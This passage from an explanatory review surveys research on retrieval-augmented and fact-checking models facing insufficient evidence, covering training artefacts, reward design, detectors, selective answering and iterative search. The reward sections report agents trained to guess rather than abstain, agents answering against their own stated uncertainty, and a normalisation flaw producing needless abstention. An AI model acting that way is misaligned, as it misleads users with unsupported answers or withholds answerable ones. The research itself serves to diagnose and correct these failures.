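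The models may have been partly judging whether each statement was true. Every statement in the test was true, so a model that recognised the science facts would tend to accept them whatever evidence it saw, and one that did not recognise the MuSiQue statements would hesitate even with complete evidence. Such a model would also be using memory, but to judge the statement itself rather than to fill in a missing step. Alternatively, MuSiQue may just have been harder to read, since each piece of its evidence averages about 110 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 10 for EntailmentBank. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

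When Cheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to check the evidence for relevance, completeness and redundancy before deciding, its accuracy on incomplete EntailmentBank sets rose from 34.4% to 62.9%, but its accuracy on complete sets fell from 97.4% to 88.2%. The original instruction to rely solely on the evidence had not been enough, but the model could evidently detect many of the missing facts when told to look for them. The checklist was less useful on WiCE, where it cut accuracy on complete sets from 68.4% to 49.8% and lowered overall performance.

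To test directly whether models fill the gap from memory, researchers could, for instance, teach the missing fact to one copy of a model but not another, then give both the same incomplete packet. If memory fills the gap, the copy taught the fact should accept the packet more often. The closest evidence we have is from Joren and colleagues, who found that models could also give many of their correct answers from insufficient context without any passages. This doesn't explain the wrong answers, for which the model had no correct fact to recall. The language models in *INTEGROUND* also date from 2024, and the large difference between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a reason not to assume later models behave the same way.

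### Learning the wrong sign of insufficiency

A claim labelled NEI has no decisive evidence, so whoever builds a training set must choose what to show the model instead: a marker indicating that no evidence was found, a passage about something else, or a passage on the right subject that leaves the claim open. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu and colleagues tested how this choice affects what a model learns.

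They used SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, and trained copies of a small text classifier called DeBERTa to label claims as supported, refuted or NEI. The supported and refuted examples were comparable for every copy. The evidence attached to the NEI claims was different:

- Empty evidence was a fixed marker with no content.
- Irrelevant evidence came from unrelated claims or documents.
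- Position-based evidence consisted of non-decisive sentences from predictable places in a document.
- Near-miss evidence shared many words with the claim but did not settle it.
- Cited evidence came from a document cited for the claim, but not from the part that settles it.

The copy trained on empty evidence labelled every new example of empty evidence correctly. All five copies then labelled 54 cases in which human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient, so the right label was always NEI (not enough information).

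| NEI examples in training | Labelled NEI | Labelled supported | Labelled refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Position-based | 0.0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Irrelevant | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Near-miss | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Cited | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The copy trained on empty evidence recognised none of the 54 cases. The sample is small, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only 6.6%. The same drop from a perfect score to zero occurred on larger sets of near-miss and cited evidence, with three classifiers and five training runs of each.

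During training, the marker always meant "not enough information" (NEI), and passages with real content were always labelled supported or refuted. The classifier could therefore get every NEI example right by looking for the marker, and it never saw a real passage that left a claim open. When it was later given such passages, it assigned NEI an average probability of only 1.3%. In effect, it could only label real text as supported or refuted, so it guessed between them whenever the evidence was incomplete. Irrelevant passages were slightly better NEI training examples, but a model can recognise those by their subject without learning to notice a missing fact.

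This failure also affects claims that need several facts. The researchers took such claims from the HoVer dataset and removed one supporting fact from each to make "not enough information" examples. A classifier trained on empty evidence recognised none of these examples, whereas one trained on examples with a missing fact recognised 75.6%. The first classifier gave a 98.1% probability of *supported* to the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. No one checked the HoVer examples by hand, so a few may still have had sufficient evidence.

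Qiu and colleagues found that a narrow set of training examples can also nearly eliminate an ability that a model already has. Without further training, Qwen2.5 7B recognised related but insufficient evidence in 96.3% of the 54 human-checked cases, although it overused the NEI label, giving it to 45.3% of all test examples when the true share was 34.5%. After training in which all the NEI examples were empty, it recognised only 1.1% of the human-checked cases. After training on a mixture of all five kinds of evidence, it recognised 85.6% and used NEI about as often as it should.

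Because only the NEI examples differed between training runs, these experiments show that the examples caused the failure. Training on a mix of evidence largely fixed it in DeBERTa too. A copy trained on all five kinds of evidence recognised 91.5% of the human-checked cases, compared with 17.8% for a copy trained on only the empty, irrelevant and position-based kinds. Including related but insufficient passages evidently mattered more than the variety of examples.

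The failure was not universal. On another set of 114 human-checked cases, the insufficient passage came from the same document as the decisive one. DeBERTa trained on empty evidence recognised 89.8% of these passages as insufficient, while SciBERT, a classifier designed for scientific text, recognised none. The passages averaged about 24 tokens, compared with 217 for the near-miss and cited cases that annotators had confirmed. DeBERTa may therefore have treated short evidence as a sign of absent evidence, without judging whether the content was sufficient.

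A high score on recognising insufficient evidence can be just as misleading. SciBERT trained on position-based evidence recognised all 114 cases of insufficient evidence, but given the same claims with decisive evidence, it labelled only 0.6% correctly. It had learned to return "not enough information" (NEI) for almost everything. To find out whether a model can tell sufficient from insufficient evidence, a developer needs to test it on the same claims with and without the decisive facts.

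These findings apply most directly to models trained for fact-checking. They don't show that GPT-4o or other general-purpose models accept partial evidence for the same reason, since we don't know what examples of insufficiency those models were trained on. General-purpose models also recognise irrelevant packets much more reliably than partial ones, but that could be because partial packets are harder to judge.

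### Rewards that favour guessing

Even a model that notices a gap in the evidence may answer anyway if training has rewarded it for answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over expressing uncertainty. The previous section showed this for evaluation scores. The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely.

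In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained search agents with a reward similar to the penalised scores in the previous section. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *λ* points. On such a question, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability *p* of being right is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). The last column of the table shows the expected reward for answering with a 40% chance of being right.

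| Penalty *λ* | Answer when *p* is above | Expected reward at *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.40 |

The first row is the usual exact-match reward, which gives credit only for an answer that matches the key. A designer would need a penalty of 9 for wrong answers to make an agent answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

This rule applies when the agent has retrieved the passage that settles the question. If it hasn't, Yang and colleagues award only *α* points for a right answer, where *α* is less than 1, and the threshold rises to *λ*/(*α* + *λ*). In their main experiments *λ* was 0.1 and *α* was 0.25, so the thresholds were about 9% with the key passage and 29% without it. Setting *α* to 0 would suit someone who wants strict confinement, because a right answer without the key passage would earn nothing. The threshold would then be 100%,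 and it would never be worth answering without the passage.

The formula shows which choice earns more on average, but a model may not learn to make that choice, or may misjudge its own chance of being right. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested what happens in training. Their agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, with at most four searches per question and three passages per search. To create questions without sufficient evidence, the researchers removed the passages that stated the answer and kept searching until they found no more.

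Before training, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 47% of the questions with deleted evidence. The researchers then trained it with the exact-match reward on questions that all had answers. Within 100 steps, abstention fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs, even though the prompt still allowed the model to abstain. The formula predicts this result when *λ* is 0.

The fall from 47% overstates how much judgement the model lost. Every model in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was available. Qwen must therefore have been abstaining on many questions that it could have answered by searching well, and most of what training removed was a general tendency to abstain. Reducing that tendency was partly an improvement, but the exact-match reward does nothing to preserve the useful part, which is abstaining when the evidence is missing.

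A model may also keep the ability to abstain without using it. Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had trained with an exact-match reward, abstained on 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence when it used its original prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining. When Yang and colleagues gave it a prompt that did, it abstained on 36.6% of them, but also on 30.2% of questions with intact evidence, so it still wasn't distinguishing well between the two. In the same comparison, Qwen abstained on only 1.4% of the deleted-evidence questions after exact-match training under a prompt that allowed abstention. Perhaps training suppresses abstention more thoroughly when the model can try it and gets no reward.

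Varying the penalty for errors gives stronger evidence that the reward matters. In runs with the penalty *λ* set to 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, models abstained on 31.3%, 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted. Accuracy with the normal collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9% at the higher penalties. Abstention remained fairly common even without a penalty, probably because the training included questions with deleted evidence, for which abstaining earned a full point. A developer can therefore discourage guessing by penalising errors, by training on questions that deserve an abstention, or both.

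The full training method was only moderately successful at teaching agents when to abstain. Besides the penalty, it included worked examples of careful searching, because the researchers mainly wanted agents to search past repeated false claims. The trained Qwen abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of those with intact evidence. A version of Llama 3.1 8B did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively.

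### How normalisation can cancel the penalty

A detail of the training method can keep a penalty from having the effect its designer intended. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same question several times. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so that better-than-average attempts become more likely. The standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.

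Suppose the model abstains in two of a group's eight attempts and answers wrongly in the other six. The abstentions earn 0 and the wrong answers earn −*λ*, so the average is −0.75*λ*. Each abstention is 0.75*λ* above the average and each wrong answer 0.25*λ* below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.433*λ*, gives +1.73 for an abstention and −0.58 for a wrong answer, so *λ* cancels out. A penalty of 0.1 would therefore push the model towards abstaining as strongly as a penalty of 3.

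This cancellation happens only in groups without a right answer. Suppose two attempts are right, two abstain and four are wrong. With a penalty of 0.1, the average reward is 0.2, so the abstentions fall below it and become less likely. With a penalty of 3, the average is −1.25, so the abstentions are above it and become more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these effects but not their direction.

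Hard questions produce many groups in which every attempt fails, so even a tiny penalty can have a large effect. When Yang and colleagues used the standard method with *λ* at 0.1, abstention on answerable questions reached 61–79% within 50 steps, even though under the formula answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above about 9%. Here the mistake led to too much caution rather than too much guessing. They solved this by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the size of the penalty in the training signal.

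### Answering while several answers remain possible

A search agent that lacks evidence can usually gather more instead of guessing or abstaining. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must find a red cylinder under one of four cups. If the first two cups it lifts are empty, a guess has a 50% chance of being right, while lifting a third takes one more step and shows where the cylinder is. An ordinary reward for the final answer favours lifting the third cup, even without a penalty for errors.

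The researchers tested three small vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, on visual games and simulated robot tasks. Before each action, the model listed the answers it still considered possible, such as cups 2 and 4. For the games, the simulator could calculate exactly which answers were consistent with what the model had seen. The researchers told the models to answer only once the evidence identified a single answer, but the models often guessed sooner. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the model's own list still named several answers, the models gave a final answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

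These models recognised the uncertainty, since they had just written that several answers were possible, but they failed to act on it. Memory doesn't explain this failure well, because a model can't remember where a randomly placed cylinder is. If models that read text behave in the same way, one could write that no passage gives the country Alder is in and then return *supported*.

Training on the final outcome lowered accuracy on average, by 1.0 point with one method and 5.1 points with another. Sin and colleagues point out that an outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same credit as a well-supported answer. Before this training, one of the models, Qwen3-VL 4B, answered correctly before it had sufficient evidence in 11.5% of attempts, and after it had sufficient evidence in 11.0%. Rewarding every right answer would therefore have reinforced guessing about as often as careful work. The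 model also learned nothing from many groups of attempts, because every attempt in the group had failed and earned the same reward.

The researchers then trained the models with a reward based on the evidence available at each turn. In the example with the cups, guessing scored about −7.4 whether or not the guess was right, and lifting another cup scored about 0. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average. After training, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had themselves named several answers.

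The models did not consistently get better at judging the evidence. Over all turns, their lists of possible answers were more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others, and their answers were no more likely to be right when given with the same amount of evidence. The models did better because they waited longer before answering. This is causal evidence that changing the reward can change when a model answers, even if the model gets no better at recognising what is missing.

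How far the result extends to retrieved text is less clear. The games had a fixed set of possible answers, and a simulator could calculate which ones each observation ruled out, but nobody can do this as exactly for a set of web pages. The line that a model writes may also differ from what determines its action. And the models already answered too early before the researchers applied any reward, so we can't learn from the experiment where the habit came from.

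### Reading silence as refutation

Most of the errors described so far involve accepting a claim too readily, but a model can also treat a lack of support as evidence that the claim is false. Thakur and colleagues recorded an error of this kind, in which a model replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item in Minecraft. A test with only two labels can't detect this error. In *INTEGROUND*, for example, "not entailed" is the correct label both when the evidence contradicts a statement and when it doesn't address it.

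The SciFact experiments distinguish false support from false refutation. On the human-checked cases, where the evidence neither supported nor refuted the claim, DeBERTa trained on cited evidence chose *supported* 7.4% of the time and *refuted* 24.7% of the time. SciBERT trained on empty evidence chose *refuted* in 42.6% of cases. A developer who checks only for false support could miss a large share of the verdicts that the evidence doesn't justify.

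A source's silence is sometimes evidence against a claim. If a complete list of Acme's founders leaves out Mira, then Mira did not found Acme. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the source would be to mention the fact if it were true. Suppose the source would mention the fact with probability *d* if it were true, and would never assert it if it were false. Finding no mention then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 1/(1 − *d*). If *d* is 90%, as it might be for a thorough register, the odds rise tenfold. If *d* is only 10%, as it might be for a few passages from a large collection, the odds rise by about 11%, which is far too little to justify labelling the claim *refuted*.

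*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) shows how much the distinction can affect an overall result. GPT-5 mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and another model, GPT-4.1 nano, checked claims from a sample of them against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and did not settle the other 30.5%. A system that counted every unsupported claim as false would have reported an error rate of nearly 32%.

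The checking model may itself have refuted claims too often. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and classed 37 claims as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as having insufficient evidence. These are only totals, so we can't tell how many of the rejected refutations were claims that Wikipedia supported and how many were claims it didn't settle. The net change is in the direction we would expect if the model sometimes mistook missing evidence for contrary evidence, but 99 verdicts from one model are weak support for a general tendency.

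Each explanation for false support could also account for false refutation. A model with no information about an item may treat that lack as a sign that the item doesn't exist. A classifier that has learned to reserve NEI for empty evidence must label every real passage *supported* or *refuted*. And if all the training claims are either true or false, guessing *refuted* will sometimes earn a reward, while NEI never will. The SciFact experiments provide causal evidence that training examples affect false refutations. The other two explanations plausibly apply to this error too, but that remains an interpretation until someone varies the information a model has, or how training rewards it, and counts false refutations separately.

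## Can missing evidence be detected before the model answers?

Software can catch many incomplete packets before a user sees an answer, but even the best detectors miss some gaps and reject some complete packets. Researchers have tried four main kinds, which take different inputs:

| Detector | Input | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rater | Question and packet | Whether the packet contains everything needed for a definite answer |
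| Entailment model | Claim or proposed answer, with one or more passages | Whether the text establishes or contradicts it |
| Confidence measure | Question and packet, often with the model's draft answer | How likely the model is to be right |
| Set verifier | Question, proposed answer and all the passages | Whether the packet as a whole supports the answer, refutes it or does neither |

A sufficiency rater can run before the answering model starts, but an entailment model or set verifier needs a statement to check. In fact-checking, that statement is the claim, but for a question the system must first draft an answer, which it can withhold if the check fails.

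### Asking a model whether the packet suffices

Joren and colleagues built their rater by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro written instructions and one worked example. The instructions tell the model to list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic. The model then answers each question and labels the packet sufficient or insufficient. For the Acme claim, the list should include which country Alder is in, which the model can't answer from a packet without that passage.

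The rater was right on 93.0% of 115 question-packet pairs that people had labelled. The published rates imply that it accepted four insufficient packets and rejected four sufficient ones. Without the worked example, its accuracy fell to 87.0%. An entailment model that checked the packet against the known correct answer scored 82.6%, accepting only three insufficient packets but rejecting 17 sufficient ones.

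With only 115 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 96%. In 2026, Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test, giving the same instructions to a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, on almost 75,000 packets from six datasets. They compared sufficient and insufficient cases built from the same source material. The model earned one point for rating the sufficient case higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would score 50%. It averaged 78.4%, with a low of 67.6% on NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events.

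A yes-or-no rater earns (1 + *s* − *u*)/2 points for each pair, where *s* is 1 if it accepts the sufficient case and 0 if it rejects it, and *u* is the same for the insufficient case. Averaged over all pairs, this score is the mean of the rater's accuracy on the two kinds of case, so it can be compared directly with ordinary accuracy. The original rater also scored about 93% by this measure on the hand-labelled pairs, so the scoring method doesn't explain the drop to 78%.

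The new pairs were probably harder, since many differ by a single passage. Some of the apparent errors may also come from the labels, because Chen and colleagues treat the packets for MuSiQue's answerable questions as sufficient, whereas the earlier rater called more than half of them insufficient. Chen and colleagues also cut each passage to 1,600 characters for GPT-6 Luna, which could have removed a needed fact. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume a rater will be 93% accurate on a new collection.

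### Removing details from valid evidence

Fact-checking researchers studied missing evidence before today's language models existed. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues trained three text classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on three fact-checking datasets. They took claims that all three classifiers had judged correctly and removed a sentence or an optional phrase from the evidence. People then decided whether the remaining evidence was sufficient.

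The classifiers detected 63% of the gaps when part of a date was missing from the evidence, but only 21% when an adverb or similar modifier was missing. For example, one claim was that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still shows that Rutowski revised it, but not how much.

The researchers also sampled 1,000 cases in which all three classifiers judged the shortened evidence sufficient. People judged 430 of these insufficient. In another 1,000 cases, all three classifiers judged the evidence insufficient, and people agreed in 972. The classifiers' unanimous judgments were therefore much more reliable when they found the evidence insufficient.

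ALBERT detected missing evidence most often but was the least accurate when the evidence was sufficient, while BERT showed the opposite pattern. Training on automatically shortened evidence raised all three models' F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, by up to 17.8 points on this test.

### Combining an entailment model with a language model

In *INTEGROUND*, entailment models were generally stricter than language models about incomplete evidence, so Cheng and colleagues tried to correct the language models by adding an entailment model's predictions to their prompts. Averaged over their four datasets, the language models then caught more incomplete and uninformative packets but also rejected more complete ones.

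A stricter way of combining an entailment model with a language model did more harm than good. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested a system that accepted a definite verdict only if the two models agreed and otherwise returned "not enough information" (NEI). The test covered 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, and both models received the same five retrieved sentences for each claim.

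For Qwen3 8B, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overrode 133 correct ones. NEI was the right label for 50.4% of the claims. Qwen3 already used it for 63.9%, and the rule raised that to 71.8%. The rule could only change definite verdicts to NEI, so it could not correct claims that Qwen3 had wrongly labelled NEI.

The entailment model also worked poorly in this pairing because of how the researchers combined its scores. It judged each sentence separately, and the formula for the final verdict compared support only with contradiction, ignoring the neutral score. In one case, 97% of the weighted score was neutral. Support made up 55.1% of the remainder, above the 52% threshold, so the model returned *supported* for a claim that the evidence did not settle. It gave a definite verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that should have been labelled NEI.

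Still, when Qwen3 and the entailment model gave the same verdict, they were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Qwen3 alone. A system could use agreement to decide which verdicts a person should check, rather than abstaining whenever the two models disagree.

### The answering model's confidence

A system can also estimate how likely the answering model is to be right by looking at the probabilities of the words in a draft answer, asking the model whether the draft is true, or sampling several answers to see whether they agree. Using a small Qwen model, Chen and colleagues tested these three measures and an entailment check on the draft. On the invented news in NeoQA, these methods scored the sufficient packet higher in only 50.3–52.0% of pairs, barely better than chance. The model couldn't have learned the events in training, yet its confidence hardly depended on whether the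 packet contained the answer. A larger model might do better.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measured confidence before the model drafted anything. They gave the model the question and evidence packet and asked it to choose between answering and seeking more information. Its confidence was the probability it gave to answering. To train this estimate, they sampled several answers from the same packet and used the share that were correct as the target. If seven of ten answers were correct, the target would be 70%.

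A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still fail to show that evidence is missing. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with a complete packet and 10% of the time with a partial one. If it sees both equally often and always reports 50% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence can't distinguish the two packets. Li and colleagues therefore also require confidence to change by as much as the chance of success does.

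Training helped on both counts. For a 27B Qwen model on three-step MuSiQue questions, the Brier score fell from 0.182 to 0.092. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence lowered it to 0.123, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not require better judgement of the evidence. But a measure of how closely changes in confidence followed changes in success rose from 0.27 to 0.72, and from 0.43 to 0.63 for Kimi K2.6.

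Li and colleagues call a set of retrieved passages sufficient if it lets a particular model reach the right answer, so an incomplete set can be sufficient for a model that remembers the missing fact. Chen and colleagues argue that sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, whichever model reads them. The second definition is needed when a model must answer only from retrieved evidence, because even well-calibrated confidence can rest on what the model remembers.

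### Selective generation

To keep the correct answers that models give from insufficient packets, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, in a method they call selective generation:

1. The answering model drafts an answer and estimates its chance of being right. For open-weight models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct. For proprietary models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each.
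2. A separate model labels the packet sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two signals into a probability, predicts whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system returns the answer if the predicted chance of its being right is above a threshold, and abstains otherwise.

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, raises selective accuracy.

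An invented example shows how the sufficiency label can help. Let *c* be the model's confidence, and let *s* be 1 if the packet is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the regression has learned the weighted sum *z* = −2 + 3*c* + 1.5*s*, so the predicted chance that the answer is right is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

| Question | Confidence | Packet | Predicted chance of being right | Draft answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
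| A | 90% | Sufficient | 90% | Right |
| B | 95% | Insufficient | 70% | Right |
| C | 80% | Insufficient | 60% | Wrong |
| D | 70% | Sufficient | 83% | Right |
| E | 20% | Sufficient | 52% | Wrong |

If the system answers everything, coverage is 100% and selective accuracy is 60%. With a threshold of 65%, it answers A, B and D, so coverage is 60% and selective accuracy is 100%. At the same coverage, confidence alone would select A, B and C, and the sufficiency label alone would select A, D and E. In either case, only two of the three answers would be right.

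In experiments, adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by up to 2–10% over using confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset. The largest gain, more than 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions with the highest scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions.

The sufficiency label didn't help Gemma on MuSiQue, where the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and the researchers suggest that its confidence already predicted most of its errors. Even when the packet was sufficient, Gemma answered only 23.3% correctly, so a sufficient packet was little reason to trust its answer.

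The gains might be larger with a better label. To save computing time, the researchers used a smaller rater, which had scored 87.8% on the 115 hand-labelled pairs. It split long packets into chunks and labelled a packet sufficient if any single chunk was sufficient. If the three Acme passages fell into different chunks, this rater would probably label the packet insufficient even though it was complete.

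Selective accuracy also counts question B as fully correct, although the packet did not establish its answer. The method therefore reduces wrong answers without confining the model to the packet. A developer who needs confinement would have to reject every packet labelled insufficient and accept lower coverage.

### Scoring the packet as a whole

*SURE-RAG* measures whether the retrieved passages support an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Qiu and colleagues use a trained classifier to score how far each passage supports or refutes the proposed answer. A second, simpler model then combines the scores, taking into account whether any passage covers the central claim, how strong the best support and refutation are, how much the passages disagree, and how uncertain the retriever was. The system answers only if *supported* is the most likely label and its probability, minus a penalty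 for uncertainty, is above a threshold.

On a test built from HotpotQA, *SURE-RAG* had an average F1 score of 0.895 across the three labels. Averaging the separate passage scores gave 0.652, and GPT-4o scored 0.728 on a sample of the questions. A single classifier that read all the passages at once scored 0.889, so the advantage seems to come from considering the passages together, whatever the method.

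The individual features are harder to justify. Removing the coverage or conflict features made almost no difference, while removing the retriever's scores lowered the result to 0.837. Those scores came from how the researchers built the test, but with scores from an ordinary keyword search the result was 0.835, which is a better guide to how a live system would perform.

The researchers also measured risk, the share of returned answers that the packet did not support. At 30% coverage, risk was 16.4% with *SURE-RAG* and 25.9% with averaged passage scores. At 70% coverage, both risks were above 53%, but there may have been too few supported answers for either to be much lower. If a third of the proposed answers were supported, which fits the published figures, even a perfect verifier would have a risk of 1 − 0.333/0.7, or about 52%, at that coverage.

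A bigger concern is that the method did not transfer well. On HaluBench, a collection of longer and more natural answers, *SURE-RAG* scored only 0.334 at detecting unsafe answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.739. Other systems have also done poorly on real claims. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

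Chen and colleagues built a detector called RINSE that assesses the whole packet without needing a proposed answer. It adds three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains text that could be an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state resembles its state on sufficient packets. RINSE averaged 83.7% on the paired test, compared with 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna. It typically took 36.5 milliseconds per question. The scoring favoured RINSE somewhat, because RINSE gives a graded score, while GPT-6 Luna's yes-or-no labels tied on 26–57% of pairs. On packets from real retrievers, the gap was smaller, with RINSE at 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna at 80.0%.

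RINSE may also have benefited from shortcuts in the test. In the IIRC dataset, choosing the packet with more passages was right 89.1% of the time. RINSE scored 92.6% there, but 77.3% on pairs with equal numbers of passages, almost the same as GPT-6 Luna.

### Training the model to abstain

Training the answering model to say "I don't know" would avoid the need for a separate detector. Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B, using 2,000 HotpotQA examples. In one version, they chose 400 examples with insufficient evidence and changed the answers to "I don't know". With training, the model's abstention rate fell from 9.2% to 2.0%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. The results on MuSiQue were similar.

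The choice of examples may explain this failure. Only 44% of the packets in that HotpotQA set were sufficient, so roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 examples had insufficient packets. Relabelling 400 of them left about 720 that still trained the model to answer from incomplete evidence.

More consistent examples worked better. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) gave a 3B Qwen model four packets of evidence for each training question: unrelated, partial, just sufficient, and sufficient with extra text. The model learned to abstain on the first two and answer on the others. On new questions, it abstained on 93.4% of the insufficient packets and favoured answering on 83.3% of the just-sufficient ones. A copy of the model trained only on answers never abstained.

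Another method trained on the same packets but used a special rejection word, and did not directly train the model to switch its decision between the partial and sufficient packets. It abstained on 92.5% of the insufficient packets and favoured answering on 93.0% of the just-sufficient ones. The more elaborate training raised abstention on insufficient packets by 0.9 percentage points, but lowered the preference for answering on just-sufficient ones by 9.7 points. Most of the benefit probably came from showing the model the same question with and without enough evidence.

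### When abstention is enough

A stricter threshold usually prevents some speculative answers but also causes some needless abstentions. Chen and colleagues measured both effects by running RINSE before 12 models that they had already told to reply "unanswerable" when the evidence was missing. Without RINSE, the models still answered 63.6% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and they answered 86.1% of those with sufficient evidence. With RINSE, these shares fell to 51.1% and 78.3%.

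Whether RINSE is worth using depends on how often packets are incomplete. If 20% are, RINSE prevents about 2.5 speculative answers per 100 questions and loses about 6.2 answers from sufficient packets. At that rate, it is worth using only if a speculative answer is at least 2.5 times as bad as a lost one. If 38% of packets are incomplete, the two numbers are about equal. Medical or legal users might accept the lost answers at either rate, but someone looking for quick suggestions might not.

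Abstention alone is enough when another search is unlikely to help and a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. For example, a lawyer asking about a closed case file may only need to know that the file doesn't settle the question. Abstention is also enough when a person can easily take over. In both situations, the detector must still be accurate on the user's own documents, or most of the abstentions could be mistakes.

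*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) argues that when the retrieved evidence answers only part of a question, a model should answer that part and abstain on the rest. A single sufficiency label for all the evidence doesn't allow this. The paper also cites an experiment by Setiawan in which instructions to abstain worked well for missing evidence but not for misleading evidence. A sufficiency detector can miss misleading evidence too, because it checks whether the evidence is complete, not whether it is correct.

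Abstaining also leaves a question unanswered when the passage needed is in the collection but the retriever missed it. If that passage is the one on Alder, abstaining avoids a speculative verdict, but the user still doesn't learn where Acme's founder was born. A detector could start another search instead, but the label "insufficient" alone doesn't identify the missing fact or what to search for.

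## How does a system decide to search again, and for what?

To turn a judgement of insufficiency into a useful search, a system has to work out which fact is missing and write a query that can find it. Active retrieval does this in a loop:

1. Retrieve: search with the question or claim, and put the best passages in the packet.
2. Judge: check whether the packet is sufficient, and answer if it is.
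3. Name the gap: state which needed fact the packet lacks.
4. Write a query for that fact, using any names or dates that the packet has supplied.
5. Merge: run the query and add the new passages to the packet, leaving out duplicates.
6. Stop or repeat: judge the packet again. Answer if it is now sufficient, abstain if the budget of searches has run out, and otherwise return to step 3.

On the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France, the loop might run like this:

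| Search | Query | Passage found | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The founder of Acme was born in France | Mira founded Acme | Where Mira was born |
| 2 | Where was Mira, the founder of Acme, born? | Mira was born in Alder | Which country Alder is in |
| 3 | Which country is Alder in? | Alder is a city in France | Nothing |

The later queries contain the names Mira and Alder, which do not appear in the claim. Rewording the claim could have produced them only by a lucky guess. The last query also asks which country Alder is in, rather than whether it is in France, so it could equally find a passage that refutes the claim. With a budget of two searches, the right verdict would be "not enough information" (NEI).

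A mistake at any step can spoil the result. If the model associates Alder with France and accepts the packet after two searches, it never runs the third. The result therefore depends heavily on the feedback trigger, the signal that starts another search.

### Searching when the model is unsure

Some early systems searched on a schedule. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) introduced IRCoT, which searches after each sentence of reasoning it writes, using that sentence as the query. After writing that Mira was born in Alder, IRCoT would search with that sentence, which contains the name it needs.

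Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, replaced the schedule with a test of the model's confidence. Their method, FLARE, drafts the next sentence without using any retrieved passages. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, FLARE keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it searches and rewrites the sentence using the new passages.

FLARE writes its query from the draft, but an error in the draft can mislead the search. For example, the model might write that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. FLARE either deletes the uncertain words from the query or has a model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods worked about equally well.

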